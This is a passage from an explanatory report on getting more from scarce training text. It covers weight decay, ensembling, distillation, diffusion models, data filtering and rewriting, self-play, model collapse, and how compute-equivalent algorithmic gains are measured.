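This is compatible with the overfitting penalty because P is constant only for a given strength of weight decay. At a fixed strength, the penalty grows with model size and should eventually make a larger model worse. Kim and colleagues raised the decay from 0.8 to 3.2 as their models grew, and cut the passes from 16 to 8. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 reduces P by about 70%. In the example with 250 million parameters, their constants for the stronger decay move the best stopping point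 from 8 passes to about 16. When no text is repeated, strong decay raises the loss at every compute budget. With 250 million distinct tokens, it gives a lower loss than weaker decay only above about 3 × 10^18 FLOP.

### Judging a recipe by its limit

Researchers usually compare training recipes at equal compute. That makes little sense when compute is plentiful but text is scarce, because it favours a recipe that lowers loss quickly over one that eventually reaches a lower loss on the same text. Kim and colleagues therefore compared the losses that recipes approach as compute grows without bound. For a single model with well-tuned weight decay, the loss approaches 3.43 as the model grows.

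Ensembling has a lower limit on loss. The developer trains several networks on the same text, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, then averages their scores for each possible next token. The networks learn partly different patterns and make partly different mistakes, some of which cancel out in the average. With 300-million-parameter networks, the loss approached 3.34 as the number of networks grew, and three were enough to get below 3.43. Two such networks together also had a lower loss than a single network with 600 million parameters.

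A large ensemble did better when its members trained for more passes over the data and with weaker weight decay than was best for a single network. Each member overfit more, but the ensemble's limit fell from 3.34 to 3.27. Letting both the number of networks and the size of each grow without bound lowered the limit again, to 3.17.

Kim and colleagues translated losses into data by measuring how much text the standard recipe needs to reach the same loss. It needs 5.17 times as much text, or a little over a billion tokens, to reach a loss of 3.17, and 2.29 times as much to reach 3.43.

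These limits are extrapolations, and 3.17 is the limit of a curve fitted to other limits. Each curve over model size was fitted to only four sizes, although repeating the single-model fit with three random seeds changed its limit by at most 0.02. The figures for trained networks are safer. The best single model was equivalent to having 2.09 times the data, and an ensemble of five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each was equivalent to having 3.75 times the data.

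An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run because every member has to process every token. Distillation reduces that compute by training a small "student" network to imitate a better "teacher". Here the teacher was an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter networks, with a loss of 3.32. A single 300-million-parameter student was trained on a mixture of text generated by the teacher and the original 200 million tokens. The student reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary network of its size, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit with an eighth of the parameters.

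Distillation can help even when the teacher and student are the same size. A 300-million-parameter network trained on real text and text generated by another network of that size roughly matched the 3.43 limit for single models. The process added no outside information, so the gain must have come from better use of the original text. Kim and colleagues cite theoretical work that treats this self-distillation as an implicit ensemble of the teacher and the newly initialized student.

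The gains carried over to benchmarks. The researchers chose training recipes by loss alone and ran three standard benchmarks only at the end. On average, the best ensemble beat the best model trained without the stronger weight decay by 9%.

They also continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while a single model trained with the original settings on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but that overstates the effect of ensembling. About half of the improvement over the original settings at 4 billion tokens came from smaller batches and repeated passes over the data, and the 73-billion-token model used neither.

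### Diffusion models

Another way to get more from the same text is to change the prediction task. Standard language models, called autoregressive models, always predict the next token. A diffusion language model is trained with a random share of the tokens hidden, and it predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. Each pass hides different tokens, so the same passage gives the model a new set of predictions to make.

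Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 autoregressive and 100 diffusion models on 25 to 100 million distinct tokens. With little compute, the autoregressive models performed much better. But on 100 million tokens, they reached their best loss of 3.71 after 50 passes and then got worse, while the diffusion models were still improving at 500 passes, with a loss of 3.55. Fitting the effective-data formula gave an R* of about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for autoregressive models.

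Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same crossover at a larger scale. They trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion distinct tokens of Python code for about 150 passes, and the diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one on coding benchmarks. In smaller tests, a diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion distinct tokens performed about as well as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion.

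Both groups used a weight decay of 0.1, which Kim's experiments suggest is far too weak for an autoregressive model trained repeatedly on the same text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with 257-million-parameter models and 100 million tokens. At 0.1, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the autoregressive model 3.88. With strong weight decay for both, the losses were 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for autoregressive. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so the two are about level. Most of the reported advantage therefore seems to have come from comparing diffusion models with poorly tuned autoregressive ones. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It attributes the data efficiency of diffusion models mainly to the random hiding of tokens, and reports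 that autoregressive models can match it with dropout and weight decay.

Hiding some of the earlier tokens does seem to help a little by itself. Xu and colleagues kept strong weight decay and added a second training task, predicting the next token with some of the earlier tokens hidden. This lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text, but it requires processing every batch twice.

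Ensembles have also done well in NanoGPT Slowrun, a contest that gives entrants 100 million tokens and unlimited compute, and in which the lowest loss wins. *NanoGPT Slowrun* (qlabs.sh, 2026) reports that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens. This tenfold gain in data efficiency is twice Kim's estimate, although the two baselines differ.

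### The algorithm sets the exchange rate

How much compute it takes to replace a given amount of missing text depends on the algorithm. In Kim's experiments with the standard recipe, compute beyond a certain point replaced no text, because larger models and further passes over the data raised the loss. With stronger weight decay, additional compute was equivalent to training on another 200 million tokens, and ensembling added the equivalent of several hundred million more.

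The five-network ensemble still gains little for the compute it uses. If each network makes 16 passes over the data, as Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb for ensembles implies, training the ensemble takes about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could train a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 21 billion fresh tokens. The ensemble made 200 million tokens as useful as 750 million. A developer would choose it only if the other 20 billion tokens did not exist or were very expensive.

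Better algorithms can also change how the rate varies with scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. Rotating a molecule rotates the forces with it. Some architectures have this rule built in, while others must learn it from examples. Architectures with more of the rule built in had larger scaling exponents for data, parameters and compute, so their advantage grew with scale. Training an ordinary network with a penalty for breaking the rule did not have the same effect.

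### From millions of tokens to trillions

Kim's recipes, by contrast, appear to change the amount of text needed by a constant factor. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the limits of each recipe. The fitted exponents were all between 0.23 and 0.24, and the predicted losses with infinite data were between 1.89 and 1.96. If the exponents and the infinite-data losses were each identical across recipes, the fivefold reduction in text would hold at every scale.

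The fits are not precise enough to establish that for trillions of tokens. At the middle of each range, the standard recipe at 10 trillion tokens would be about 0.14 above its final loss, and the combined recipe would be about 0.10 above its own. The predicted lead is less than 0.05, smaller than the 0.07 spread between the fitted final losses. A modest error in those final losses could erase the saving or multiply it.

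The compute required is a more immediate obstacle. Scaling the five-network ensemble in proportion to 10 trillion tokens would mean 70 trillion parameters per network and about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, more than half a million times Chinchilla's training compute. Developers at that scale could run only a mild version of the recipe, and the limits are weak evidence of how well that would work.

Simple repetition has better evidence, at least for a few passes, because Muennighoff and colleagues tested it with 8.7 billion parameters and 44 billion distinct tokens. For more passes, the proposed laws give different predictions. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with up to 600 million parameters and found that repeats lose value as models grow and as distinct text per parameter rises. For Chinchilla's size and data, their fitted law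 implies that unlimited repetition would add the equivalent of only about 0.8 trillion tokens, while Muennighoff's constant of 15 implies 21 trillion.

Chai and Xiong find the opposite trend, with repeats keeping their value for longer when the training budget has more tokens per parameter. They calculate the value of repeats directly from measured single-pass losses and argue that inferring it from a fitted law, as Qin and colleagues do, magnifies small errors. However, they used no weight decay, while Qin's group tuned it. Neither study trained models close to Chinchilla's size, so the evidence supports at most about four passes for a large model.

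Predictions for diffusion models are even less reliable. Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted a formula for the compute at which diffusion overtakes autoregressive training, and for 10 billion distinct tokens it gives about 10^24 FLOP. Ni and colleagues saw the crossover on coding benchmarks with the same number of distinct tokens and no more than about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The two studies used different text and measures of performance, but a gap of almost seventyfold gives reason to doubt extrapolations to trillions of tokens.

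The small experiments apply most directly where text is already this scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues note that, after filtering, one large web collection has about 100 million tokens left for languages such as Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian.

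## Improving the data by filtering and generating it

Usable text is scarce even though raw text is plentiful. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had collected about 240 trillion tokens by the end of 2022, roughly 170 times as much as Chinchilla's training text. Much of it is spam, menus, keyword lists and copies of other pages. Developers use compute and research effort to pick out the useful part, and increasingly they use models to write new text. Training data is therefore partly a product of compute and algorithmic research.

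### How a filter works

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) is a controlled comparison of datasets. Participants select text from the same pool of web pages and train models with the same code and settings, so any difference in the results should come from the text they selected. The main score is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 100.

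They built their own dataset, DCLM-Baseline, in four steps. First, a program extracts the readable text from each page's code. The text that Common Crawl supplies led to a score of 20.7, while two stricter extraction programs led to 24.1 and 24.5. Second, simple rules remove pages that are not in English, repeat themselves heavily or contain hardly any common words such as "the" and "of". Third, another program removes near-copies. Finally, a classifier scores the remaining documents, and the developers keep the best 10%. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) ran the same code on a random sample of the pool. The simple rules left 13% of the tokens, and the whole procedure left 2.1%.

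The classifier, fastText, is tiny compared with most language models. It gives each word and each pair of neighbouring words a learned weight, averages the weights over a document, and turns the result into a probability that the document resembles a set of good examples. Li and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, and the other half were good examples from two sources: popular posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers mostly written by GPT-4.

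The result depends heavily on the choice of good examples. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 with this set, but 35.7 when Wikipedia articles were the good examples. Stricter selection also helped, since keeping the best 20% of documents instead of the best 10% lowered the score to 38.7. Human judgements of quality were a poor guide to which documents help. Adding sources with a good reputation was also unreliable. In smaller tests, mixing in Wikipedia, books and scientific papers raised the score of C4, an older web dataset, from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered that of DCLM-Baseline from 31.1 to 29.9.

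### How much compute filtering saves

The project's best-known figure is a 6.6-fold reduction in training compute compared with Meta's Llama 3 8B. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline with some added code and mathematics. It scored 64% on MMLU, while Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, scored 66%. On an average of 53 tasks, the two scored 45.4 and 46.3. By the 6ND rule, training took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP for Li and colleagues' model and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama 3 8B.

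That figure probably overstates the dataset's benefit. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, far beyond the point where more text brings much improvement, so a large difference in compute corresponds to a small difference in performance. The training methods differed too. A more direct comparison uses the same model and settings for DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, another heavily filtered dataset. The model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 44.1 after 140 billion tokens, while the model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9 after 280 billion. Better selection therefore saved at least half the compute.

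In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), Apple researchers went further by choosing training text to suit the tests. They took practice questions from benchmarks, ranked 10 million web documents by similarity to each question, and scored each document by its best rank for any question. They then trained a fastText classifier to recognise high-scoring documents and used it to sort the full collection. To measure the effect, they trained more than 500 models and fitted scaling laws to the benchmark results. To match DCLM-Baseline on ten benchmarks, models trained on the new selection needed 1.8 times less compute with one pool of web text and 2.5 times less with another. They needed 4.7 times less compute than models trained on text selected without a quality classifier. Dividing 4.7 by 1.8 suggests that the DCLM classifier by itself reduces the compute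 needed by a factor of about 2.6.

However, the model trained on the same selection averaged 44.2 on 39 other benchmarks, below DCLM-Baseline's 46.3. When the method targeted those 39 benchmarks instead, the model scored 46.4 on them and still matched or beat DCLM-Baseline on the original ten. Targeting a broad set of benchmarks seems to select text that is useful in general.

Classifiers are still improving. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that sorts English web text into quality tiers, with the better tiers repeated more often during training. Under the same repetition schedule, training with this classifier was 1.35 times as compute-efficient as training with the DCLM classifier, measured by loss on general web text.

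### Could pruning beat the power law?

These savings are constant factors, so they don't change the shape of a scaling law. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) showed mathematically in *Beyond neural scaling laws* that discarding the right examples could turn a power law into an exponential one. Each halving of the error would then require only a fixed number of extra examples, rather than multiplying the amount of data by some factor.

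Their theory concerns a perceptron, a simple network that sorts points into two classes by drawing a flat boundary between them. A "teacher" perceptron labels random points, and a "student" tries to recover the teacher's boundary from them. When the training points are chosen at random, the student's error falls only in proportion to 1/P, where P is the number of points, because most new points lie far from the boundary and add little information about its position. Keeping only the points nearest the boundary avoids this waste.

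If the fraction of points kept is fixed, however, the error falls exponentially only at first and then returns to the 1/P law. For the exponential fall to continue, the fraction must shrink as the pool grows. The pool therefore has to grow faster than the training set, so the method saves more training compute than raw data. When data is scarce to begin with, the student learns more from the easy points than from the hard ones.

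The theory also requires a nearly perfect measure of difficulty. In practice, a rough first model has to estimate which points lie near the boundary. If that model's boundary is 10 degrees off, keeping less than 24% of a large pool has no benefit. At 20 degrees the limit is 46%, and keeping less than the limit brings back the power law.

In experiments with image classifiers, error fell faster than a power law over the range tested. On ImageNet, a large and already well-curated collection of photographs, most of the ten difficulty measures performed poorly, and even with the best ones, Sorscher and colleagues could discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that such methods generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, which is where the exponential gains should appear.

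The idea has not carried over well to language models. SemDedup, a method from some of the same researchers that removes documents with similar meanings, scored 27.1 in Li and colleagues' comparison, slightly below the unfiltered baseline's 27.5. A filter that kept the text that a small model predicted best scored 29.0. On the open web, the hardest documents to predict are often garbage, so keeping the hard examples keeps much of the text developers want to remove.

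### Larger budgets favour looser filters

Sorscher's theory recommends harder pruning as data grows. For web text, the measured trend runs in the opposite direction. The Apple researchers compared selections that kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of a pool, and fitted the best percentage to the training compute:

best percentage = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25

The formula gives 4% at 10^20 FLOP and about 22% at 10^23. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so it does best with the most relevant text. A larger model can also learn from text that is less relevant but more varied. No text was repeated in these runs, so a shortage of good documents does not explain the trend.

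When data is scarce, the case for loose filters is stronger. Mohri and colleagues compared a 670-million-token sample of raw Common Crawl with five filtered versions. They tuned the number of passes over the data and the weight decay, and measured loss on three cleaner collections of text. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the raw sample eventually gave a lower loss than every filtered version. Adding documents with their words in random order did little lasting harm, and most of these additions improved a 330-million-parameter model given enough training. Shuffling destroys grammar but keeps related words, such as "Paris" and "France", in the same document.

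The strictest filter had left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, so the experiment compares a little good text, repeated many times, with a lot of mediocre text. Raw text also needs more training to match filtered text when the pool is larger. A billion-parameter model trained on raw text outperformed one trained on text from the RefinedWeb filter (the simple rules described above) after about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, but needed about ten passes through a pool of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that training on the whole 240-trillion-token pool would give better results than using that filter at around 10^30 FLOP. This is about 2,000 times the compute they estimate for the largest current pretraining runs, and the pool is 24,000 times larger than any they tested.

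*Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) distinguishes curation that only gets a model to a given performance sooner from curation that makes the final model better. On Mohri's evidence, quality filters for web text mostly do the former. They remain valuable while compute is limited, and for the largest data pools it will be limited for some time.

### Rewriting the web and writing textbooks

Filtering can only select from existing documents, so researchers also use models to rewrite them. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) used a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite pages from C4 in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. Training on the original and rewritten pages together was about three times as fast as training on the originals alone.

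Nvidia applied this at scale in Nemotron-CC, a web dataset in which 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens are rewritten text. The Apple researchers explain that Nvidia rewrote the lowest-quality documents once and the best ones in five styles. The extra versions increase the share of good material without repeating it word for word. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a similar approach for German, where good text is scarcer. The developers scored pages from 0 to 5 for educational value and rewrote those that scored between 1.5 and 2, just short of the standard.

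*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes phi-1, a Microsoft model for writing short programs. Its training data combined about 6 billion tokens of public code, selected by a classifier trained on GPT-4's judgements, with about a billion tokens of textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch. A 350-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered code levelled off at 12% on a programming benchmark. Filtering the code raised the score to 18% with far less training, and adding the synthetic textbooks raised it to 20%. The full phi-1, with 1.3 billion parameters, reached 51%. Much of that last gain came from a final round of training on exercises that resemble the benchmark's questions.

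Compute comparisons overstate the savings from such models because they leave out the compute used to train the earlier models that these depend on. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which was distilled from the larger BERT and kept 97% of its capability with 3% as much training compute. But DistilBERT could not exist without BERT, and phi-1's textbooks could not exist without GPT-3.5. The omission matters little if many small models share one teacher, but it matters a great deal if the aim is to build a model better than any existing one.

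### Self-play

In board games, developers have replaced human examples altogether. The first version of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned partly from records of games between strong humans. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with the rules and random play, as *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes.

Its network looks at a position and produces two things, a probability for each possible move and an estimate v of who will win. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore possible continuations, 1,600 times in all. This yields a new set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's own set, p. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1. Training then reduces

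(z − v)² − Σ π log p

along with a small penalty on large parameters. The first term pulls the network's forecast towards the true result. The second has the same form as a language model's loss, except that the target is the move distribution found by search instead of a token that a person wrote. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. An identical network trained on human games was better at predicting human moves but weaker at Go. In a later version, the network alone had a rating of 3,055, and adding search raised it to 5,185.

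AlphaZero, the next program, extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. For chess, it played 44 million games in nine hours. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and fewer than a hundred to train the network on them, so nearly all the chips were generating data. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

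### When generated data helps and when it fails

Go's rules supply something that ordinary text generation lacks. A language model that writes new text draws only on its training text and on random numbers, so its output cannot contain more information about the world than the original text did. Generated data can add information only if something outside the model contributes it. For AlphaZero this was the rules, for phi-1 a stronger model, and in other cases it can be a program that checks answers. (Self-distillation is no exception, because it only makes better use of the existing text.)

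Without such a source, training on a model's own output can make each generation worse than the last, which researchers call model collapse. A simple example is to draw n numbers from a bell curve, estimate the curve's mean and variance from them, draw n new numbers from the estimated curve, and repeat. With the usual maximum-likelihood estimate, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/n) each round. For n = 100, only 37% of it is left after 100 rounds. Similarly, a word that makes up one in a thousand tokens has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000. A model trained only on that sample would not learn to use it, so rare words tend to disappear first and do not return in later generations.

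Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Performance declined much less when each generation also trained on 10% of the original text.

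The experiment discarded most or all of the old data at each step, which few developers would do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each generation's output to the existing data. They proved that, for linear regression, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replaces old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial value if the data accumulates. Small language models trained on children's stories showed the same contrast. Keeping the real data prevents the collapse but does not make the generated data useful.

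A checker can select which generated data to train on. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) studied models that calculate properties of matrices or summarise news. Training on unselected output made both worse, but selecting the output with a verifier, even an imperfect one, prevented the decline. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning on common-sense questions, used an answer key to find the reasoning that led to correct answers, and retrained the model on it. The model then scored 72.5%, compared with 60.0% after training on the answers alone. Reinforcement learning on language models applies the same principle on a much larger scale.

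General web text has no such answer key, and a quality classifier is a weak substitute. *IMU-1* (2026), for example, describes a small model whose training text includes synthetic textbooks, filtered by the same kind of educational-quality score as its web pages. That score can remove a badly written chapter, but it was not designed to catch false claims in a well-written one. Mohri and colleagues expect such false text to do lasting damage. Their large models could ignore random strings, but a model will learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if it reads this often enough.

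### Is better data algorithmic progress?

Studies of AI progress usually measure the growth in compute and attribute the remaining improvement to algorithms. Beren Millidge (2025) argues that most of this remainder comes from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training method as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. He adds that Scale AI and Surge AI, which produce training data, each earn about a billion dollars a year, mostly from AI developers.

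Millidge calls data "better" when it is closer to the tasks people care about or, as he admits, to the benchmarks. He suspects that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures that. He presents the argument as a judgement from experience and proposes testing it by training old and new architectures on old and new datasets with the same compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a version of this experiment. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. They evaluated the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one improved scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute, while switching recipes between the same years was equivalent to using 3.7 times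 the compute.

Multiplying the two factors overstates their combined effect. Their product is 44, but Patel and Han measured a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. They describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a dataset effect to a recipe effect accounts for 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but the gains overlap heavily when measured in compute saved.

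They also doubt that the ratio holds for large models. Small models have little spare capacity and benefit most from careful data selection, which fits the evidence on looser filters. Their measure also misses what they consider the main contribution of better architectures and training methods, which was to make very large training runs possible.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give data a smaller role. They estimate from Li and colleagues' results that, at scales of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, most historical web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency. They ran no data experiments of their own and call the estimate highly uncertain.

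The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because the factor of three describes most of the older datasets. Gundlach and colleagues put DCLM-Baseline outside that range, with a claimed tenfold gain. They also say that UltraFineWeb, the 2025 dataset in Patel and Han's comparison, could have a larger effect. If both estimates are right, much of the progress in public web data is recent.

### The answer depends on the yardstick

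A deeper difficulty is that loss cannot rank datasets in any neutral way. A model's expected loss on a test text is the sum of two parts:

loss = entropy of the test text + mismatch between the model and that text

The entropy is the irreducible loss, and it is lower for predictable text, regardless of how valuable the text is. The mismatch depends on how closely the training data resembles the test text. Given enough compute and data, the best training set for predicting random web pages is random web pages. A filter that removes spam therefore makes the final model worse at this task, because the model no longer learns to predict spam. The same filter may appear to be a large improvement when the model is tested on science.

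Researchers therefore tend to compare datasets by benchmark scores, but the choice of benchmark matters just as much. Using the Apple selection instead of the unselected pool cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests common-sense language understanding. In Patel and Han's results, the Pile did much worse on OLMES than the older OpenWebText, probably because the Pile contains patents, medical papers and program code, while OLMES mostly tests everyday English. The ranking of their recipes also depended on the measure, with GPT-NeoX's doing worse than GPT-2's on OLMES at the largest budget but better at predicting held-out educational web text.

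This also limits what the work by Gundlach's group can show about data. A commenter on *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, an online discussion of Millidge's essay, reasoned that the group's account of past gains left room for data to contribute only a factor of three. A co-author of the study replied that the group had not claimed this. Their efficiency measure uses loss, so it can miss improvements on real tasks.

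Benchmark results give Millidge's claim good support for small models and public data. The claim remains untested for the largest models, whose developers do not publish their datasets. Epoch AI also finds data a plausible explanation for much of the progress but is not convinced that its effect is large enough, since some studies that tried to exclude synthetic data and distilled models still found very fast gains.

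Whether to call this progress "algorithmic" depends on where the improvement came from. A classifier is a method, and anyone who has it can run it again on the same archive. The benefit of textbooks written by a stronger model comes partly from the compute used to train that model, and answers written by paid experts are a new input that someone has to keep buying. Gains from these sources can also run out at different times. As Patel and Han note, most of the datasets they compared are selections from the same Common Crawl, and selecting from it again can yield only limited further gains.

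## Measuring how much compute a better algorithm saves

Patel and Han's factors of 12.0 for datasets and 3.7 for training recipes are compute-equivalent gains. A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which an old method's compute would have to grow to match a new method's performance. Researchers use this unit for architectures, optimizers and datasets because it lets them compare these different improvements with each other and with growth in compute itself.

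### From a saving to a larger budget

Let L_old(C) be the lowest loss that the old method can reach with C FLOP, and L_new(C) the lowest loss that the new method can reach. The compute-equivalent gain at that budget, g, is the number that satisfies

L_old(g × C) = L_new(C)

Effective compute is the physical compute multiplied by this gain:

effective compute = g × C

Suppose the old method needs 3 × 10^21 FLOP to reach a loss of 2.2 and the new method needs 10^21. The gain is 3, so a developer with 10^21 FLOP can now train a model that used to take 3 × 10^21. If the gain is the same at every scale, a developer who uses 3 × 10^21 FLOP can train one that would have taken 9 × 10^21 with the old method. Effective compute is defined relative to the methods of a reference date. If methods have improved threefold since then and physical compute has grown tenfold, effective compute has grown 30-fold.

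A large gain in compute efficiency often lowers the loss only slightly. With the refitted Hoffmann constants, a threefold gain at Chinchilla's budget lowers the loss by 1.4%, from 1.974 to 1.946. A researcher who mismeasures the loss by that much, perhaps because two models use different tokenizers, could find a threefold gain that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

### Saving compute and saving data

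A method can make better use of parameters, of text, or of both. Let a be the factor by which it multiplies the value of each parameter, and b the factor for each token. The Hoffmann formula becomes

L = E + A/(aN)^α + B/(bD)^β

When text is plentiful, the developer can choose N and D freely, and the gain is a × b. A method with either a = 4 and b = 1 or a = 1 and b = 4 cuts the compute needed to reach any given loss to a quarter.

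The two methods save different amounts of compute when text is scarce. If a developer has 0.35 trillion tokens, a quarter of Chinchilla's text, and trains on each token once, the old method needs 1.04 trillion parameters to match Chinchilla's loss under the refitted constants. The method with a = 4 needs 260 billion, so its gain is still 4. The method with b = 4 gets as much from the text as the old method would from 1.4 trillion tokens, so it needs only 70 billion parameters and its gain is about 15.

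With less than 0.19 trillion tokens, the old method can't reach Chinchilla's loss at any model size. Better use of parameters doesn't help, because it doesn't lower the minimum loss, E + B/D^β. The method with b = 4 can reach Chinchilla's loss with as little as 0.05 trillion tokens, so its compute-equivalent gain is infinite between those two amounts of data.

Some methods do well on one measure and badly on the other. Kim and colleagues' five-network ensemble needs much less training text, but its compute-equivalent gain is far below 1 for a developer who has plenty of text.

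Studies of progress over time have measured savings in both compute and data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* describes two of them. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that most algorithmic progress in image recognition saved compute rather than data. Dorner (2021) studied programs that learn games and simulated robot control by trial and error, and found that the experience needed to reach a given performance halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task.

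### Retraining to a fixed score

The most direct way to measure a gain is to train old and new models to the same score and compare the compute each needed. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. They re-implemented popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. All the models were trained on the ImageNet photographs, so a better dataset can't explain the result.

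The rate of improvement depends on the task. In English-to-French translation, Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 model matched a 2014 model with 61 times less compute, an average efficiency gain of almost fourfold per year.

Retraining also gives a result for only one level of performance, and AlexNet's accuracy was low by 2019 standards. At a much higher level, the compute savings may be impossible to calculate, because AlexNet might not reach it with any amount of compute. Another approach is to hold the resources fixed and measure how much performance improves. In 2022, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits, kept its size, and cut its error rate by 60% with modern training techniques. Converting that into a compute-equivalent gain would also require measuring how much the 1989 method improves with more compute.

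### Fitting a trend to published models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues inferred the gain from published results, because retraining many old language models would be slow and expensive. They collected more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023 that had been tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection. For 231 of these models, they knew the perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text.

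They then added time to the Hoffmann formula. Each year's better methods multiply the value of parameters and tokens by constant factors:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Y is the model's publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants α′ and β′ are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff, so with N and D held fixed it grows at the rate α′ + β′. The compute needed for a given loss therefore halves every

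ln 2 / (α′ + β′) years

For example, if the value of a parameter doubled every 24 months and the value of a token every 12, the compute needed would halve every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version has separate constants A and B for each test text and omits the irreducible loss, which their data could not estimate reliably. It gives a halving time of 8.4 months, or a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to 3.

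The uncertainty is large. The preprint of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. The version published at NeurIPS gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, which is wider even though a 90% interval is normally narrower than a 95% one. That range is equivalent to an annual efficiency gain of 1.5 to 64 times. The choice of formula probably explains much of the width, because pooling the preprint's ten best versions of the formula gives an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

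The estimate is uncertain partly because methods and scale improved together. A model from 2020 usually has both newer methods and more compute than one from 2016, so it is hard to determine from the fit which of them lowered the loss. The formula's measure of algorithmic progress also includes gains from better text, which it can't separate from gains from better use of the same text.

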